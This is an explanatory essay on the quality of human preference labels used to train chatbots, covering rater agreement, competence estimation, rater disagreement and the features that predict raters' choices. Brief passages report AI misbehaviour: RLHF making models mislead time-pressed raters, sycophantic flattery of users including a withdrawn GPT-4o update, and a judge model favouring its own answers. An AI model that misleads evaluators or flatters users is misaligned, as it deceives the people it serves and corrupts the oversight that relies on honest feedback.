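Kumar and colleagues also conclude that training doesn't close the gap, but their evidence is mixed. In one of the four datasets, the crowdworkers had an hour of training. They agreed with the experts less (a kappa of 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.74 to 0.84) on whether a response explored the other person's feelings. But they agreed with the experts more (0.70) than the experts agreed with each other (0.35 to 0.56) on whether it expressed warmth. Nobody tested untrained crowdworkers on the same conversations, so we can't tell how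 much the training helped.

For one dataset, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine measures, the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be because the crowdworkers and the support seekers both gave inflated scores out of politeness. But most of the questions asked how far the response would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for, and the person knows that better than a communications expert does. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on these questions, so they were reliably measuring something other than what the person felt, perhaps good technique.

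### Agreement among professionals

Few public datasets contain both expert and lay comparisons of the same chatbot responses. One is MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). It contains 10,461 pairs of responses, each labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers. The experts are people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

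In MultiPref, the two experts gave different labels for 50.1% of the pairs, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). About a quarter of the dataset's labels are ties, so many of these disagreements may be between one expert who saw no difference and another with a mild preference. Overall agreement among the raters was also low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 in *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

Both pools nevertheless ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, at least on the pairs where each pool was unanimous. A developer who only wants to know which of the six is best could therefore save money by using crowdworkers. The matching rankings are less reassuring for training, because a ranking averages over thousands of labels, while a reward model also has to learn which kind of response is better for which kind of prompt. Labels from two pools that agree on the best model overall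 can still train a reward model to score answers to chemistry questions differently, for example.

In HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, physicians judged whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. OpenAI's researchers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Their agreement on the rest is weaker than it looks, because they judged that the response met the criterion 77% of the time and so would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4.

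Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that physicians agreed more when they rated within their own specialty (p = 0.40), but the test was weak because the data didn't record specialties. They used a language model to sort the prompts by specialty and guessed each physician's field from the prompts that person had rated. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose ratings were unusual reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

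For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. People in the same occupation then compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write the tasks. It selected them by experience (at least four years, and 14 on average), a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It recruited additional professionals for the grading.

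The graders agreed about 71% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. OpenAI's contractors agreed 73% of the time in 2022, on a slightly different measure. The professionals didn't agree more often than contractors ranking chatbot responses, even with an hour for each comparison, probably because the work they graded was harder to judge. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how close the two options are, and a developer can't use it to compare the competence of raters who judged different things.

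### Making errors easier to notice

A competent rater can also miss an error because it sits in the middle of a long answer. Bologna and colleagues tested sentence-by-sentence rating as a remedy. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, some as a whole and some one sentence at a time, with three physicians rating each answer.

Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 with whole answers to about 0.9 with single sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. This makes sense because a physician can check a claim about a drug on its own but often needs the whole answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant.

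Randolph's kappa, the study's measure of agreement, may exaggerate the gain for correctness because it assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every rating equally often. If nearly all the sentences are correct, physicians who approve everything will get a high score without noticing any errors. A better test would be to plant errors and count how many the physicians find under each method.

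Rating six sentences took about 460 seconds, nearly twice the 239 seconds it took to rate the answer. Rating only three sentences gave much the same results as rating six, so a developer could get most of the benefit in about half the time.

Preference training may also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that it could make people with limited time more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, without making the model much better at the task. A rater who passed a test on an earlier model's answers may therefore not be competent to judge a later model's.

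### Testing raters on known answers

The most direct way to measure a rater's competence is to mix in pairs for which the developer already knows the better response. For example, a developer might include 20 of these pairs and keep the raters who get at least 16 right.

| How often the rater is right in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
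| 90% | 96% |

The test removes nearly everyone who guesses, but it also removes more than a third of raters who are right 80% of the time. Adding more test pairs would make the test more accurate, but the developer would have to pay for more labels that provide no new information.

Test pairs work best for questions of fact. Two poems about a goldfish have no answer key, and a developer who writes one is testing whether raters share the developer's taste. Easy test pairs mostly measure attention. To measure whether raters notice errors, a developer can copy a good answer, change one detail, such as a drug dose, and check whether raters prefer the original. Test pairs also have to look like ordinary work. If raters recognise them or share them with colleagues, the results show how raters behave when they know they are being tested.

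### Estimating competence without an answer key

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where nobody knows the right answers. As Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain, it estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. In a simple version, every rater has one accuracy, and the method works like this:

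1. For each pair, take the majority's choice as the provisional answer.
2. Work out how often each rater matches the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the chance that each answer is right, counting accurate raters' votes for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new chances until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose an expert picks the better response 95% of the time, two lay raters each pick it 70% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. Over 100 pairs, we would expect all three to agree on 47. The expert would disagree with both lay raters on 11, and each lay rater would disagree with the other two raters on 21.

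The expert is in the majority on 89 pairs and each lay rater on 79, so step 2 gives them accuracies of 89% and 79%. In step 3, the method looks at the 11 pairs where the expert is alone and compares the odds on each side:

$$\frac{0.89/0.11}{(0.79/0.21)^2} \approx 0.57$$

Odds of 0.57 to 1 mean a 36% chance that the expert is right, so the method still favors the lay raters' label. But their agreement on those pairs now adds less to their estimated accuracy, because the method no longer treats their label as certain. When it scores everyone again, the lay raters' estimated accuracy drops to about 75%, while the expert's stays at about 88%. By the third round, the expert's lone vote has just over a 50% chance of being right. The estimates eventually settle at the true values, 95% for the expert and 70% for the lay raters, which gives the lone vote a 78% chance. A simple majority vote would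 have got most of those 11 pairs wrong.

The method can identify the expert because the lay raters agree with the expert (68% of the time) more often than with each other (58%). That only happens if the lay raters' mistakes are independent. If they both made the same mistakes, perhaps because they both prefer the longer answer, this pattern would disappear even though everyone was as accurate as before.

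| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the expert | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy of each lay rater | 70% | 70% |
| Expert agrees with a lay rater | 68% | 68% |
| Lay raters agree with each other | 58% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of the expert | 95% | 68% |
| Estimated accuracy of each lay rater | 70% | 100% |

When the lay raters share the same mistakes, the expert disagrees with all of them on 32 pairs and is right on about nine in ten of those. Yet the method scores the lay raters as perfect and the expert as careless. Adding more lay raters who make the same mistake wouldn't change the result. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often preferred responses with dead links, may have shared a mistake in this way, in which case a rater who clicked on the links would have looked unreliable.

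More recent methods combine this kind of estimate with training. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value, $\alpha_k$, for each rater $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ chooses A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point higher than B, a rater with a trust value of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and a rater with a value of 0 chooses A 50% of the time. A rater with a value of −1 chooses A only 27% of the time, so the method treats that rater's labels as evidence for the opposite choice. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because the reward model connects their labels.

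The formula gives the same predictions if every score and every trust value changes sign. The labels alone therefore fit two opposite conclusions about who is reliable, and the method has to start by assuming that the majority is reliable, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. In simulations where most raters were reliable, the method reached the right conclusion about 99% of the time, but if most raters are wrong, it will treat them as reliable and reverse the good raters' labels. The raters in the study were simulated and judged the movements of simulated robots. A human majority could also be reliable overall but wrong about one kind of answer, and a single trust value for each rater can't represent that.

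*RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method applied to the 227 raters in MultiPref. It found a large group with high estimated reliability and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight. Models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chatbot test, than models trained on the unweighted labels. This suggests the weights were useful, but AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that the raters with low weights were wrong. Their low weights may reflect carelessness in some cases and knowledge that most raters lacked in others.

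A developer can guard against shared mistakes by checking a few disputed pairs against an outside source. In the shared-mistakes example, checking ten of the 32 pairs where the expert disagrees with all the other raters would typically show that the expert was right on about nine. This makes better use of an answer key than testing raters on random pairs, most of which everyone would get right.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

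Raters can also appear competent by secretly asking a language model which response is better. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that share by about half. These figures are old and come from a writing task. The problem may be worse for preference labels, because a rater only has to copy a choice, which leaves no text for the developer to examine.

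Attention checks offer little protection against raters who use chatbots to answer for them. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system to answer online surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A chatbot would presumably also do well on test pairs about facts, so a developer who keeps the highest scorers might select the raters who cheat.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's guidelines forbade raters to copy AI-generated content, and both vendors took measures to stop them from using language models. Raters also had to justify each preference in writing, which gives developers some text to check. Wang and colleagues don't report how many raters broke the rule.

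Labels that crowdworkers secretly get from a model aren't obviously worse than their own. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median kappa of 0.60, and much better than the crowdworkers did. A crowdworker who secretly used it would probably have looked more like an expert. But the developer would be paying for a human judgement and getting a model's, which it could have bought more cheaply and labelled as a model's.

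Raters' secret use of chatbots also undermines the methods for estimating competence. Language models have their own biases. For example, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. If two of three raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and the Dawid–Skene method will rate the third, who read the answers, as less accurate.

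## Disagreement between competent raters

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every pair of responses has one right answer, so when two raters choose differently, it treats at least one of them as mistaken. That makes sense for the question about freezing eggs, but two careful raters can prefer different poems about a goldfish without either making a mistake.

Whether conflicting labels can both be valid depends on what the developer wants to learn from them. If the developer wants to know what each rater would choose on reflection, both labels are valid if each rater would stand by their choice after learning the relevant facts. If the developer wants to know which response was better for the person who wrote the prompt, at most one label is valid, and the raters may not know enough about that person to tell which.

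### Ambiguity, taste, values and error

Competent raters disagree for at least four reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and colleagues give examples of each from real preference datasets.

Competent raters sometimes disagree because the request is ambiguous. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response was a speech about being robust and scalable, and the other showed the command prompt where a user would type a database command. Raters who think the user wanted to practise commands will prefer the command prompt, while raters who think the user wanted role play may prefer the speech. Both labels can be right given how each rater understood the request, and the user could have made the intended meaning clear with one more sentence.

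Raters can also differ in taste. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of things to consider, and the other answered in 53 words. Two raters may understand this request the same way but want different amounts of detail.

Differences of values are harder to accommodate than differences of taste. A developer can handle differences of taste by giving each user the style they like, because someone who likes short answers rarely minds if other people get long ones. Differences of values can extend to what other people are told. For example, one user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the idea while the other listed some ways. A rater who objects to hitting animals won't want anyone to receive that list. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest personalised models for differences of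 values too, but a personalised answer wouldn't help here, because what is good for the pet doesn't depend on its owner's views.

Finally, raters may disagree because one of them made an error. For example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator, a number whose powers produce every number in a group. One response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A mathematician who skims this response might prefer it because it sounds confident, but would probably withdraw the label after reading the response carefully.

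A developer can often tell these cases apart by clarifying the request for the two raters and then pointing out any factual errors. If they still disagree, the cause is probably taste or values.

### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied how common such disagreements are in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they used the labels from before NVIDIA, where some of the researchers work, filtered out disagreement. They compared each rater's helpfulness scores for the two responses, and treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

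One study counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

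| What raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the request meant | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
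| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Refusals probably matter more in MultiPref because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The samples were small, so the difference in errors between the two datasets could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. They say that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements. But they worked out the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. Two responses usually differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length. To show that length caused the disagreements, they would need to check that differences in length were less common in pairs on which raters agreed.

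The researchers also didn't always agree with each other about the causes, so their percentages are rough estimates. Three of them independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, which gives no credit for naming only some of the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated with partial credit, was 0.68 and 0.62.

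Errors in the responses still figure in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. Some raters may have missed an error that others noticed, while others may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. Only the raters who missed it were mistaken. These percentages don't put an upper limit on rater error, because the text can't show whether a tired rater clicked the wrong button.

The evidence shows that a reasonable person could have chosen either response in many of these pairs, but not that the raters had reasons for their choices or would make them again. Leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight should have removed many guesses, but raters don't always repeat strong preferences either.

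### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examined whether psychiatrists agree on how a chatbot should respond to messages about mental health problems. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented messages, 90 from each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and discussing practice examples. They then scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

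Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
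| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers also compared topics by the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. Disagreement was greatest on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) or supporting self-harm (0.566), and least on ADHD (0.461). The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is small. For scale, the average distance is 0.44 when two psychiatrists agree and the third is one point away.

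In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold response could put them off. Rater C wanted responses to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, and that averaging their scores hides this. For example, if two psychiatrists give a response a 4 and a 2 for boundaries, the average is 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer and a slightly too directive response. Neither psychiatrist may have seen the response that way.

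### Strict raters and similar responses

The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries, where Rater C gave 92% of responses a 2. C explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the responses that A gave a 4, C gave 96% a 2.

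This is a real difference of opinion about what a chatbot should do, but it might disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of scoring them. Suppose A gives two responses 4 and 5, and C gives them 2 and 3. Their scores differ, but both would choose the second response in a comparison. We can't tell from the actual ratings whether A and C agree about which responses are better, because C gave nearly every response the same score. But comparisons would hide C's stricter standard, which a developer needs to know about when deciding whether a response is acceptable at all.

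Krippendorff's alpha can be negative just because one rater is stricter than another. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to –1, although the two never rank a pair of responses differently. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of –0.203 for boundaries and take it to mean that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but a difference in strictness could also explain it.

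The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. For boundaries, a 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 is for one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. No score fits a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, while A could give it a 4 for recommending professional care.

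The researchers' account of Rater C also conflicts with the published rubric, where a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. They take C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw more potential for harm than the others, which would fit C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. But if C followed the rubric, C found the responses safer than A and B did, and was strict about some factors but lenient about others.

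The ICC also depends on how much the responses differ. If raters' habits and mistakes together contribute a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5 when the responses have a variance of 1 and 0.2 when they have a variance of 0.25, even though the raters are equally good in both cases. Most of the harm scores in the study were near the top of the scale, so the psychiatrists had few clearly dangerous responses to agree about. Including more such responses would probably raise the ICC for harm, even if the psychiatrists were no better at rating.

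Differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. On active listening, the three psychiatrists' average scores were within 0.4 points of one another, but the ICC was only 0.295. The psychiatrists may have valued different things, or they may have given scores they wouldn't repeat. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that no psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so we can't tell how much each possibility contributed. With only three raters, we also can't tell whether other psychiatrists with the same outlooks would give similar scores.

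Raters may also disagree because they lack information about the user. Rater B described having to picture the person receiving each response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who picture different patients are much like two raters who interpret an ambiguous request differently, and they might agree if they knew more about the patient.

### A rubric that clinicians could agree on

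Clinicians can agree fairly well about how chatbots handle suicide risk if the rubric specifies more in advance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations for VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time.

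With an earlier version, clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). *VERA-MH* (2026) credits narrower questions and a "flow structure" in the rubric with helping AI judges agree with clinicians. These changes probably also helped clinicians agree with each other.

The VERA-MH rubric also has a rule for the question that divided Raters A and C. If a chatbot fails to remind the user that it is an AI, clinicians should mark this as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm. A clinician who thinks the reminder is essential can still apply this rule, so agreement shows that the clinicians can follow the rubric, but not that they think it is right.

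Other differences between the two studies also made agreement easier for the VERA-MH clinicians. They all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and got feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Their ratings were spread across all four categories, so they had more obvious differences to agree on than the psychiatrists did. Even so, at least one clinician dissented on a quarter of the ratings. In 27.5% of the disagreements between two clinicians, one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

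Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have solved the problem in their study. They worry that longer discussions would lead experts to conform, and point out that discussion can reveal a correct answer only if one exists. The worry about conformity seems fair, but they could fix the gap in their rubric without asking any psychiatrist to change their mind.

### Keeping disagreement or repairing the task

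Some researchers argue that datasets should keep disagreement as information. In "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption that each item has a single true label. They traced disagreement to ambiguous content, differences between people, and vague guidelines. In 2022, Barbara Plank argued that variation in human labels often reflects real differences of interpretation, and questioned testing models against one correct label. In 2023, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile called for a "perspectivist" approach, which preserves disagreement instead of reducing it to a consensus. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes treating disagreement as information as "now established" for subjective tasks.

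This argument depends on raters having stable differences. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such differences among four people who had labeled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. A program identifying the person from a single label and explanation was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. But the explanations also reveal how people write, and one person's were longer than the others'. The result shows that people have stable habits, which aren't quite the same as stable opinions. Also, most preference labels don't come with an explanation.

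Discarding disagreement can also penalise a chatbot for a sensible policy. Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots' responses. They trained a reward model to predict disagreement and used it to pick the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred a response that complied. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.48 to responses that covered several interpretations. If human raters split over an ambiguous prompt, a developer who keeps only the majority label loses a sign that the prompt was ambiguous and may train the chatbot to guess what the user meant.

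The opposing view treats disagreement as a sign that the instructions are poor and need fixing. The HealthBench data support this view where information is missing. Physicians had separately marked which prompts were ambiguous or lacked context, and which concerned questions that medicine hasn't settled. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was unclear or lacked context, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine alone was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the evidence is uncertain. Adding the missing details would probably reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of its variation.

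Differences in strictness explain little of the HealthBench disagreement, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Most of the variation (81.8%) depends on the particular case and combines stable differences of opinion with judgements that a physician might not repeat. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. In a breast biopsy study they cite, pathologists who re-examined slides with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement wouldn't be worth keeping.

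Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone made a mistake. If they say what an image shows, guidelines can settle most cases, but some images are ambiguous. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs, and their disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study to find out whether clearer instructions remove the disagreement. They also warn that even subjective tasks produce some careless labels, so researchers shouldn't keep every label.

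Forcing agreement on a subjective task can make the labels less valid. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers tried to classify television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get raters to agree, and they succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

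A single preference label can involve all three kinds of task, which is another reason to split the task up as Coyne recommends. If raters disagree about whether a critique of the cover letter is under 100 words, at least one of them has miscounted, but forcing them to agree on how blunt it should be would only hide their preferences.

Clearer instructions can't settle differences of values either. A developer can get consistent labels by writing a rule about AI disclaimers, but choosing the rule is itself a value judgment. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, so that a developer can see which outlook each label reflects. They also point out that patients and carers have a stake in the answer and might see things differently from psychiatrists. But recording each rater's group isn't enough, because demographic groups don't account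 for all the differences between individual raters, according to research cited in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026).

Developers who store every rater's label can choose between the two views after collecting the data, because they can still calculate a majority. If they store only the majority label, they can't recover the individual ones. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally available only with combined labels, but Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements because the datasets' creators had kept the individual labels.

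## The reasons behind a choice

Even a dataset that keeps every rater's label usually doesn't record why each rater chose it. Suppose the correct answer about freezing eggs had also been the longer one, and two raters chose it, one because it was correct and the other because it was longer. Their labels would be identical. But in the original pair the wrong answer was longer, so the first rater would pick the correct answer and the second would pick the wrong one.

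To predict either rater's next choice, a developer needs to know which feature of the response led the rater to choose it. We can call this feature the ground of the choice. A reward model's score doesn't reveal it. Lambert points out that this one number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface.

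### If only the choice enters training

One could object that the reason behind a choice makes no difference to training, because the reward model receives only the choice. The two labels on the eggs therefore have the same effect on it. If the dataset is varied enough, it will also include pairs where the correct answer is short, and the choices on those pairs will show which raters care about length.

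The objection holds for a single label, but a dataset may contain few pairs in which the two reasons lead to different choices. Suppose the correct answer is also the longer one in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Raters who always choose the correct answer will label those 900 pairs the same way as raters who always choose the longer one. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will match 90% of the labels from raters who chose the correct answer.

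The developer's next step depends on why the raters chose as they did. If they were judging correctness, the developer can collect more pairs where the correct answer is short, and training on those labels will make the reward model rely less on length. If they were judging length, training on labels for those pairs will make the reward model worse.

A reward model can also learn the wrong preference from raters who had good reasons for their choices. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely case in Community Alignment, a public preference dataset. Emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so the researchers doubt that the raters disliked the topic. Most prompts had nothing to do with sustainability,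 and raters seem to have rejected those responses as off-topic. But a reward model trained on the labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### Relevant and irrelevant grounds

A reason for a choice is relevant if it bears on the question the developer asked. Length was relevant for the cover letter because the user had set a limit of 100 words. Length would be irrelevant if the developer had asked only which critique was more accurate.

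In HelpSteer2, formatting is a valid reason to prefer one answer over another. NVIDIA's guidelines, which Wang and colleagues published with the dataset, list four criteria in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. A rater who picks the better formatted of two equally correct answers is therefore following the guidelines. However, the same labels are a flawed measure of accuracy, because some of them reflect a preference for formatting.

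Whether flattery is relevant also depends on the question the rater is asked. The pleasure of being agreed with is part of the answer when a developer asks which response the rater likes more, but if the developer asks which response would help the user more, agreement should count in a response's favour only when the user is right.

Some reasons for preferring an answer are indirect. Longer answers often contain more information, so a hurried rater may treat length as a sign of thoroughness. This works reasonably well until chatbots start to pad their answers, which RLHF will reward if enough raters use the same shortcut. Raters who judge by length would still prefer the longer answer then, even though they would stop if they checked what each answer covered.

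### What predicts raters' choices

In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for the reasons behind raters' choices in Anthropic's early preference data. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared about 15,000 pairs of responses on features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those features to predict the raters' choices, and was right on 71.3% of the pairs it hadn't seen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. The finding attracted more attention after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025.

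In "Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo prompted models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to rate the results. The crowdworkers gave assertive answers higher scores and were less likely to report factual errors in them. Tone can therefore affect a rater's choice by changing how accurate an answer seems, and accuracy is a relevant reason to prefer an answer. A rater who picks the confident answer may sincerely believe they picked it for its accuracy.

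These studies tested features that the researchers had thought of in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead derived written principles from the preference data and used AI annotators to evaluate them. Movva and colleagues also let the data suggest the features, but with a different method:

1. The researchers take the text embeddings of the two responses and subtract one from the other.
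2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks this difference down into 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't fit other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same.

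The last step is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that measured features replace the hidden scores:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is how many more words A has. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ show how strongly each difference predicts the choice, and $\alpha$ accounts for a tendency to favour one position.

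Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets in this way. Some of the effects bear directly on formatting, confidence and flattery:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | –31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | –48 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
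| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | –14 |
| Reddit | Definitive answer without qualifications | +8 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | –8 |

Raters preferred structured formatting across the datasets, but not a confident tone. PRISM's raters were more likely to reject definitive opinions, probably because the project encouraged them to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They also disliked responses that declined to give any opinion. Critical responses that emphasised negative consequences were more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in Community Alignment. Many developers mix these datasets and therefore train on conflicting preferences.

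An average can also hide differences between raters. Bullet points were far more popular than paragraphs in Community Alignment, but an estimated 18% of its raters preferred paragraphs. Individual raters differed far more on this feature than on any other.

The Arena result shows why the developer's question matters. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals that lost were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning response often contained unsafe material. Reversing up to 1,000 of these labels raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and left its other scores about the same. The original votes may accurately record what Arena's visitors liked, since visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, but the votes are a bad guide to which response is safe.

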